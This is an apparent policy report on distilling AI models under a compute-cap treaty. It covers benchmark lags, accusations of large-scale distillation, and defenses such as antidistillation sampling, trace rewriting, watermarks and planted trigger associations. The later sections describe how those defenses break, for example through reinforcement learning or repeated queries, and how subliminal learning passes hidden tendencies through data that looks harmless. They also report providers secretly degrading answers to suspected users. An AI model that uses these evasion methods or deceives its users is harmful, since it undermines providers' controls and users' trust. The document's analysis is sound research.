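Leading AI companies routinely distil their own models to offer customers smaller, cheaper versions, according to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the same post, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, and American officials have since accused three more. The commercial models show what small distilled models can do outside a laboratory. The accusations concern developers distilling a model that someone else owns, as a developer under a compute cap might.

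### Small models sold beside large ones

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, are eight points apart on this index. OpenAI sells most of its models in several sizes. Epoch AI treats the mini versions as distilled from the full-size ones and guesses from their speed that they have several times fewer parameters.

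| Release | Full-size model | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 137.6 | 135.9 | 130.9 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 145.6 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 156.1 | 148.7 | 146.2 |

The gap between the full-size and mini models grew from 1.7 points to 7.4. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 7.4 points is roughly six months of progress. GPT-5.4 mini almost matches the full GPT-5, which is seven months older.

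People who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred the larger model only about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI adds that the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge, which fits the earlier experiments where a teacher improved reasoning far more than recall. There are no compute estimates for the mini and nano models, so we can't work out from their scores how much compute distillation saved.

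More is known about some open-weight models. Google trained Gemma 2 9B by distillation, using $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and the model scores 119.5. The 27-billion-parameter version took nearly five times as much compute and scores 122.5. Meta used codistillation for some of its Llama 4 models, in which a small model learned from a much larger one that was still being trained. The student trains on as much text as the teacher, so an outside company with access only to a finished model would struggle to copy the method. A treaty that stopped large training runs would also stop codistillation from new large teachers, but not distillation from existing ones.

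A small model can also overtake the large one it learned from. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than its largest model, Opus. He attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus checkpoints. Similarly, in 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 147.2 on the index, less than two months after Opus 4.1 scored 144.7. Anthropic has not said how much distillation contributed to that result.

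### Models trained below the MIRI draft's limit

The index also shows what developers have achieved with less than $10^{24}$ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | $8.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 113.1 |
| Yi-34B | 01.AI | November 2023 | $6.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 117.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | June 2024 | $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 119.5 |
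| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Alibaba | February 2026 | about $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ (see below) | 144.9 |

Qwen 3.5 Flash was probably trained with less than the limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, but Epoch AI gives no compute figure for it. The model has 35 billion parameters, with 3 billion active on any token. By the rule of six, its pre-training would have exceeded the limit only if Alibaba had used more than 55 trillion tokens. An earlier Alibaba model with 22 billion active parameters took $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which implies about 36 trillion tokens. Pre-training Qwen 3.5 Flash on the same number of tokens would have taken $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Reinforcement learning would add to this and could have pushed the total over the limit.

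Its score is level with that of Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025, with a margin of error of plus or minus several points. It also scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out almost exactly a year earlier, took an estimated $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, and scores 142.0. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and scores only 137.7, but OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length before answering.

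OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, trained with $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, is also under the limit. Epoch AI has no index score for it. The larger gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 but took $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train.

### The lag behind the best models

Most published measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI looked for the last date on which no model was significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

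Four months is a generous estimate, because Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 percent of many random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

Measurements from later in 2026 are closer to the longer figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September and six to seven months in cyber abilities in October. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Even these estimates may understate the lag, because companies sometimes keep their best models unreleased and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks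 than on public ones.

A half-year delay gives little protection against a dangerous ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of six releases.

Most of the leading open-weight models took too much training compute to be legal under the MIRI draft. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 took $4.4 \times 10^{24}$ and DeepSeek-V3.2 took $4.2 \times 10^{24}$. Models under the limit lag further behind the best models. Qwen 3.5 Flash came out six days after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored 11.7 points lower, a gap of ten months at the recent pace of improvement. The best models first reached Qwen's score in March 2025, eleven months before Qwen came out. One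 model is weak evidence, but an Epoch AI study from August 2025 found a similar lag, with models small enough for a consumer graphics card matching the best models within a year or less.

All of these lags come from a period when the best models kept improving and providing better teachers. If a treaty froze the largest models, small ones could keep catching up for some time through better algorithms and better use of existing teachers. An eleven-month lag today therefore doesn't mean that a cap would keep legal models eleven months behind.

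### Other reasons for the progress of small models

Distillation can explain only part of this progress. Gemma 2 9B scores 2.3 points below the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and Qwen 3.5 Flash beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each with about a fiftieth of the other model's training compute. In the controlled experiments and the scaling law, a good teacher usually reduced the training compute a student needed by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and Epoch AI doubts that the saving reaches tenfold across a broad range of abilities. A threefold saving would leave a factor of about seventeen unexplained, and even a tenfold saving would leave a factor of five.

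Training methods account for some of the rest. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. A month later DeepSeek-R1, the same model after reasoning training, scored 139.9 with only about 6 percent more total training compute. A gain of almost 7 points for so little extra compute is a problem for a compute cap whether or not anyone distils. American officials say that DeepSeek also used outputs from American models for R1, so distillation may account for part of the gain.

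Developers of open-weight models have increased the amount of training text per active parameter by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and recent models use about twenty times the compute-optimal ratio. The extra text makes a model better for its size but takes more compute to train on, so it doesn't explain why models now perform better for a given amount of compute. Better-chosen text does help explain this. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as the most that distillation could have contributed.

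Companies also copy ideas without copying outputs. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that built a program to predict protein structures within seven months of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, knowing only the outlines of how AlphaFold worked. The team's program used about half as much compute and scored 80.3 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. Several companies also had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

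Some of the apparent progress may not be real. Developers can train for particular public benchmarks, and Epoch AI suspects distilled models are especially prone to this. Lambert thinks Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look a bit closer to American companies than they are.

To measure how much distillation adds to a commercial model, a company would have to train the same model again without the teacher and publish both results. Google did this for a 2-billion-parameter model trained on a small amount of text, but none of the recent models above has such a comparison.

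### The first accusations of 2026

In a memo sent to the US House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies by using their models to train the next version of R1 (Taipei Times, 2026). According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees using its models, and it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically. These observations don't show which model the outputs trained or how much it improved.

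In a post on 23 February, Anthropic reported more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax. It identified the companies from technical records of the requests and, in some cases, from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced some of DeepSeek's use to individual researchers. The requests concentrated on programming, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

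The evidence that MiniMax wanted training data is fairly strong. Anthropic noticed the activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the timing matched MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within a day. Anthropic also concludes that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because Anthropic offers no comparison of a model before and after training on Claude's answers. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with these companies and uses the claim to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

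By April, all the major American AI companies, including Google and xAI, had accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, according to testimony to the same House committee by Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, released a memo on the subject. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes him as saying that the resulting models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also said they don't reproduce the full abilities of the originals. This fits the experiments, where student models usually performed worse than their teachers.

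### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They say that since at least late 2024 the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges. For each company, they list the American models it used and the skills it wanted, such as software engineering, reasoning and work as an agent.

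The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development, not a supplement to it. But a company could collect a huge amount of text and gain little from it, so neither scale nor sophistication shows how much of a model's ability came from the extracted text. The agencies also say that distillation greatly shortens development and reduces its cost, but they give no figures for either.

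The U.S. agencies say DeepSeek's reported figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no cost accounting of their own, and that their claim that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns is an inference without direct evidence.

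Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out after that, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later, but even then the dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 can't be right. The list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so using it as a teacher would not require access to a closed service. These errors make the advisory unreliable on which teacher models were used to train which students, but they don't undermine the claim that large-scale extraction took place, for which Anthropic provides separate evidence.

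### The Special Competitive Studies Project's report

In October, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, compiled the public evidence in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The paper adds Anthropic's further accusation, made in June, that people linked to Alibaba had more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks that spring. The total for four companies was at least 44.8 million exchanges. SCSP notes that these counts come from Anthropic and that nobody has independently verified them.

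SCSP also compared Chinese and American scores on the ECI. The best American model led by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and about 9 points by November 2025. In a later comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 158 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

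SCSP warns that this convergence doesn't show what caused it, since Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own. The timing of the campaigns doesn't help much in identifying the cause either. Most of the campaigns with known dates took place after January 2025, when the American lead had started to grow again. But American companies were also improving their models faster in that period, and Chinese companies might have fallen further behind without distillation.

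The compute figures suggest a rough upper limit on distillation's contribution. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, less than 2 points below GPT-5, which took about eleven times as much training compute by Epoch AI's estimates, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. If distillation explained the entire difference, it would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about eleven. Its real contribution was probably well below that, because Moonshot AI also had nearly six more months of progress in algorithms and data.

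### The compute behind the reported exchanges

Converting exchange counts into FLOP requires an assumption about the length of each exchange. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot AI and MiniMax together. The table applies his range to all four companies and uses the models from the worked example, a student with 30 billion parameters and a teacher with 400 billion. Claude's size is not public.

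| Company | Exchanges reported by Anthropic | Tokens | Training the student on them, FLOP | Running the teacher, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | $2.7$ to $6.8 \times 10^{20}$ | $1.2$ to $3.0 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | $0.6$ to $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ | $2.7$ to $6.8 \times 10^{22}$ |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | $2.3$ to $5.9 \times 10^{22}$ | $1.0$ to $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
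| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion | $0.5$ to $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.3$ to $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ |

Training on everything that Alibaba allegedly collected would take between 5 and 13 percent of the MIRI draft's limit. Training on any of the other three amounts would take less than 6 percent. If the agencies' "billions of tokens" means about 10 billion, training on them would take $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or less than 0.2 percent of the limit.

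The student in the worked example has $10^{23}$ FLOP left after pre-training, so it could train on any of the first three amounts and on the lower estimate for Alibaba. If the rule also counted the teacher's inference, the MiniMax or Alibaba amounts would put the project over the limit, but the other two would not. The developer could then stay under the limit by using less text. DeepSeek trained its own successful students on about 4.3 billion tokens, a few percent of even the lower MiniMax estimate.

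The real training runs probably used less text than the table assumes. Lambert explains that most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data, so many tokens go into producing a few good ones. Anthropic also says that some of the requests were meant to create reinforcement learning tasks rather than answers to copy.

Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are too few to noticeably affect its next large model, and for a broad model he is probably right. They could still make a real difference to a single skill, since a thousand well-chosen reasoning traces nearly doubled one student model's score on contest mathematics. Lambert thinks the 150 to 400 billion tokens from the Moonshot AI and MiniMax campaigns could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. By comparison, Olmo 3 used a fine-tuning dataset of only 20 billion tokens.

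### Replies and doubts

The accused companies have said little in response to these reports. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. According to SCSP, Alibaba denied a separate allegation about the supply of GPUs, but that denial doesn't address the exchanges with Claude. Ten days after the advisory, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to restrict Chinese AI models.

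Independent researchers have argued in more detail that the accusations exaggerate what distillation does. One of them, Beren, works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) describes the teacher's text as a way to get a model started on reasoning, after which most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Copying another model's text can't replace that stage, because the model has to learn from what it does itself. The usual obstacle for developers is building varied tasks and reliable automatic checks, which they have to do themselves.

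Beren also argues that the starting text is replaceable. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, without any reasoning examples, although the result was less efficient and somewhat odd. A developer can also train a model on the best of its own attempts. American companies buy worked solutions from human experts, and Chinese companies could do the same. In Beren's view, Chinese companies use American models mainly because doing so is much cheaper than hiring people.

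Lambert reaches a similar conclusion in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He thinks distillation has become less important as companies have expanded reinforcement learning, and that it now helps most when a model enters a new field where American companies are far ahead, such as research-level physics. The American agencies say that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks the timing makes it likely that Fable 5 had no effect on that model. Neither side has published data that would settle this.

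Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that if American companies could cut off access completely, it would temporarily set back some Chinese companies. Small independent companies would suffer most, and large ones with plenty of their own data less.

These arguments concern companies that want to compete with the best models and can afford large-scale reinforcement learning. They apply less well to the small models that a treaty would allow. In DeepSeek's tests, distillation from R1 worked much better than reinforcement learning for a 32-billion-parameter model. A company may therefore not need a teacher for its largest model but still need one for its small models. Under a cap, every new model would be small by today's standards, so distillation would probably matter more than it does to these companies now.

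Lambert also suggests that open-weight models may be easier to learn from than closed ones, so developers may not need access to Claude or GPT. Western companies already learn from Chinese models in this way. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines Lab used text from Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. If Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, some of Claude's ability may have reached Inkling through two rounds of distillation, but a record of Inkling's teachers would list only Kimi.

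## Limiting access to outputs and detecting distilled models

A treaty could restrict access to large models' outputs as well as the compute used to train new models. AI companies already restrict access for commercial reasons, and researchers have tested several tools for doing so. Nearly all the tests used student models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, mostly on mathematics problems. The results are therefore better evidence of which tools fail than of how well the others would work at full scale.

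### Hidden probabilities and summarised reasoning

Many providers used to return token probabilities with their models' text. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, report that many have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction. The restriction rules out ordinary logit distillation from those models. In the worked example, the developer could no longer train the student on the teacher's probabilities for 5 trillion tokens, but could still fine-tune it on 10 billion tokens of the teacher's text.

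Hiding a model's reasoning takes more away from the student. OpenAI and Anthropic now show customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested removing the reasoning altogether, using a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student from the same model family. The student scored 31.4 percent on MATH-500, compared with 67.8 percent when it learned from complete answers. Its programming performance didn't fall, perhaps because a finished program already shows most of the reasoning behind it.

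Training a student directly on summaries also seems to teach it little. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) finds that training directly on answers, with or without summaries, is "not very effective", but describes an indirect approach that gets substantial gains from the same material.

The most damaging evidence comes from Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that earlier studies measured the student straight after distillation, although a serious developer would go on to train it with reinforcement learning. In their first test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student learned either from a Qwen model's full reasoning or from material based on summaries of it. The second version was worse at first, but after reinforcement learning the gap had essentially disappeared. They found much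 the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers, using only what any customer receives. (They told the companies before publishing.)

Their explanation is that the teacher's text only has to get the student to solve harder problems some of the time, and reinforcement learning then makes it reliable. In their experiments, distillation did more to raise the share of problems a student solved at least once in many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to raise the share solved on the first attempt. Using both gave the best accuracy. Reinforcement learning alone also beat distillation alone in almost every comparison, whereas DeepSeek found the opposite with a 32-billion-parameter student. The difference may come from their teacher, a 14-billion-parameter model much weaker than DeepSeek-R1.

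The extra reinforcement learning would count toward a compute cap but would probably fit within it. DeepSeek's run on its 32-billion-parameter model took about $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP by the earlier estimate, and the student in the worked example has $10^{23}$ FLOP left.

A provider could show even less, but its outputs would then be less useful to customers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) warns that summaries can introduce false statements and leave out key logical steps. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who asks for a proof. A student model would learn from the same steps that make the proof useful to the mathematician, so the provider can't withhold them from the student model without also withholding them from the mathematician.

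### Changing the text so that it teaches less

Another approach leaves the reasoning visible but makes it bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the teacher picks each token. Because the model that will train on the text is unknown, the method uses a small proxy model in its place. For every possible next token, it estimates whether training on that token would make the proxy worse at some task, and it makes the tokens that would do so more likely.

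Testing each token by actually training on it would take far too long, so they use a mathematical shortcut. Let $\theta$ be the proxy's parameters and $g$ the direction of change that increases its loss on the task fastest. For a very small training step, the harm done by training on a token is proportional to how much more likely that token becomes when the proxy moves slightly in the direction $g$. The provider therefore keeps two copies of the proxy, one normal and one slightly damaged, and compares their predictions:

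$$\hat\Delta(y \mid c) = \frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon g}(y \mid c) - \log p_{\theta}(y \mid c)}{\epsilon}, \qquad P(y \mid c) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\log q(y \mid c)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(y \mid c)\right).$$

Here $q$ is the teacher's ordinary probability for token $y$ after the text $c$, $P$ is the altered probability, $\epsilon$ is a small number and $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the change. Running both copies of a 3-billion-parameter proxy nearly doubles the compute per token for a 7-billion-parameter teacher, the size Savani and colleagues used. The same two copies would add less than 2 percent for the 400-billion-parameter teacher in the worked example.

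The Canberra example shows how this method harms users. At temperature 1, the teacher answers "Sydney" 11.7 percent of the time. If the method adds 1 to Sydney's score and nothing to the others, the figure rises to 26.5 percent. Training on these outputs makes a student model less accurate about geography, but customers also get more wrong answers.

Savani and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. The student did worse than if it had never trained on the teacher's text, while the teacher was still 70 percent accurate. Raising the temperature alone did as much harm to the student only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20 percent. Libon and colleagues found that student accuracy fell by about 40 percent when the teacher's fell by 20 percent.

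The published sample traces show that accuracy understates how much worse the outputs become for customers. At 82 percent accuracy, the teacher's solution to a problem about a girl saving for a wallet looks normal except that it calls her "Stingy Betty". At 71 percent, the teacher begins its answer to a question about a painter's sales with a string of unrelated words and a refusal to help with painting charges, then solves the problem correctly. At 28 percent, much of the trace is meaningless fragments in two languages.

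The protection also depends on the student's developer making little effort to get around it. The original test assumed that the developer asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. When Libon and colleagues repeated the test with more realistic assumptions, simple processing of the collected text brought the student back above its undistilled level at every setting where the teacher kept at least 70 percent accuracy. With twice as many queries, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest of the five settings. An interface feature that some providers offer, and that Anthropic has withdrawn from recent Claude models, nearly cancelled the protection at all five.

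A usage limit wouldn't solve this, because altered text makes honest customers ask again more often and a provider has to allow for those repeats. Libon and colleagues found that this allowance gave the student's developer most of what it needed.

Reinforcement learning weakens the method further. Javaheri and colleagues trained students of 0.5 billion parameters on text altered at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on the two weaker alterations performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered text. The third student still did worse, but customers would not want a teacher that had lost so much accuracy.

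Later methods are meant to hinder distillation without giving customers worse answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to rewrite each reasoning trace so that it is less useful for training a student model but the answer stays correct. This reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3 percent and left it below 20 percent on two mathematics benchmarks. Stronger students lost more accuracy, and paraphrasing the rewritten traces lowered it further.

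Ma and colleagues also report that the teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 percent on one benchmark and 22 percent on the other. But the rewriting model had 120 billion parameters and the teacher had only 7 billion, so the rewriting model could correct the teacher's mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting. Ma and colleagues also didn't test students after reinforcement learning, which undid both summaries and antidistillation sampling. Their result needs to be tested the same way before anyone relies on it.

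To make its changes to a trace harder to notice, *Hiding in Plain Sight* concentrates them on the few sentences that most affect the answer. It reports weaker students but, like Ma and colleagues, considers only text that a provider releases under its own control. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (October 2026) also tries to keep traces useful while making them poor training material. In Jiang's broader comparison of nine defences, only removing the reasoning did much damage to a student's mathematics. Paraphrasing the output barely lowered the student's quality, and deliberately corrupted data mainly made its conversation less fluent.

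### Tracing a student to its teacher

A provider that can't stop others from training models on its outputs may still be able to prove that they did. A common watermark uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and see that there are more than chance would produce.

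Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for green tokens. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers, varying the share that was watermarked. The table gives the probability of a signal at least as strong as the one observed if the student had not been trained on watermarked text.

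| What the teacher's owner knows | With the student's weights | With the student's text only |
|---|---|---|
| Has a record of the marked training text | Below $10^{-30}$ with 1 percent marked | Below $10^{-10}$ with 1 percent marked |
| Has no record of it | Below $10^{-5}$ with 5 percent marked | Below $10^{-5}$ with about 10 percent marked |

The bottom row shows the realistic case, since people who distil without permission tend to use many accounts to avoid detection. The watermark had little effect on the student's benchmark scores. Further fine-tuning on human-written text weakened the watermark's signal but did not erase it. The signal was also much weaker when the owner tested the student in a different language from the marked text.

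Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, make the mark easier to learn. They use a proxy, as antidistillation sampling does, but they favour green tokens that the proxy already considers likely, because a student will absorb those most readily. To test a suspect, they measure the average probability $g$ that it gives to green tokens over $n$ different passages. If green tokens make up a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the probability of a false alarm is at most

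$$\exp\left(-2n(g-\gamma)^2\right).$$

If half the vocabulary is green and a suspect model chooses green tokens 52 percent of the time, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of passages tested. Over 1,000 passages, the probability of a share that high arising by chance is at most 0.45, a bound too weak to prove anything. Over 10,000 passages, the bound falls to 0.0003. An inspector who can query the model enough times can therefore build a strong case from a very slight preference for green tokens.

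Detection was still far from certain. In the most practical setting, where the owner doesn't know the student's architecture, can't see its weights and has no record of its training data, Xu and colleagues detected 55 percent of distilled students, compared with 24 percent for the older watermark. They had no false alarms among 100 models that weren't distilled from the teacher, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. At this fingerprint strength, the teacher scored 67 percent on school mathematics. Ma and colleagues measured almost 89 percent for the same teacher without a watermark, so the fingerprint appears to make the teacher much less accurate for customers. The fingerprint was also weaker when only part of the student's data carried it.

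Ma and colleagues instead plant a secret association in a tenth of the rewritten traces. A student that has learned it gives a particular response to a particular trigger.

| Student | Detected with 5 questions | Detected with 20 questions | False alarms with 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama 3B | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% |

The test for the green-token watermark detected almost none of the Llama students in this comparison. This doesn't contradict the results of Sander and colleagues, because they scored hundreds of thousands of tokens and this test allowed at most 20 questions. The planted association survived three attempts to remove it, all of which made the student worse at mathematics. Those attempts assumed that the student's developer had only one teacher and didn't know what to look for.

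All of these methods require the teacher's owner to mark the text before anyone collects it and to keep the key. A company that suspects a rival of distilling its model has strong reason to do this, but a government distilling from its own hidden model has no reason to. Text collected before the treaty may also be unmarked. Sander and colleagues found that without a watermark, existing tests worked only if the owner knew the exact text and had the student's weights. Tracing is therefore much better suited to commercial disputes than to the secret-teacher case, which is where it matters most for a treaty.

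A positive result shows only that marked text reached the student, which can happen by accident. People post model outputs online, and workers hired to write training data sometimes use a chatbot to do it. An inspector would need other evidence, such as payment records, to show that the developer had set out to distil.

### What a reading of the training data can miss

Inspectors might instead ask to see the student's training data. They would easily find a folder of reasoning traces, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case, which they called subliminal learning, where reading the data would not reveal what the student learned from it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts one example, in which they instructed a teacher to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats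 too, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and others have since found it in a small model from Google's Gemma family.

A filter that searched these data for mentions of cats would remove nothing. Similarly, an inspector who approved a dataset because nothing in it looked dangerous could miss an unwanted tendency in the teacher. This is mostly a problem for safety checks, because the experiments transferred preferences and give no reason to think that a student could learn chemistry or programming from lists of numbers.

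Cloud and colleagues also didn't see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models, which would exclude most distillation between rival companies. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the risk depends on how the developer trains the student, and inspectors would need to see the training code as well as the data.

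### Teachers that anyone can download

Access rules don't work for open-weight teachers because no provider controls the downloaded copies. A developer who runs a copy has its full probabilities and complete reasoning, and no provider can see the queries or cut off access. Antidistillation sampling and the watermarks above work through the provider's own software, which the student's developer doesn't have to run. Researchers have trained watermarks into a model's weights, but this can't help with copies people already have.

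In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI models while they run, most of which rely on commercial providers. The technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. Ansari finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and notes that rules enforced through large cloud companies do not cover open-weight models.

The value of limiting access to closed models depends on how much better they are as teachers than open-weight models. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. If a treaty stopped the training of stronger models, no new open-weight model could catch up, and keeping the best closed models private would prevent others from distilling the abilities only those models have. But because of the capacity gap, a small student may gain little from the best teacher, and OpenThinker3's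 developers found that QwQ-32B, which anyone can download, was a good one. Access limits would therefore be most useful for protecting abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

### Terms of use and government recommendations

The main legal barrier to distilling closed models today is contractual. Providers' terms of use restrict distillation, and a provider can close the account of a customer who breaks them. Providers can also permit distillation, and OpenAI has offered it for its own models as a paid service, as Savani and colleagues mention. These terms protect a company's business but do not limit how capable an authorised student model may become.

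In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI treat large-scale distillation by Chinese companies as a breach of these terms and recommend three responses, which AI companies are not required to adopt. Companies should watch for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. They should share what they find with cloud companies and the services that resell access. They should also "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers to make the collected text less useful.

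The third recommendation amounts to targeted antidistillation. Using it only on suspects spares most customers, but someone wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies report that the people running the campaigns already check the quality of collected text for signs of countermeasures. Some companies have started using countermeasures anyway. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, showed that the company had been adding descriptions of nonexistent tools to some sessions.

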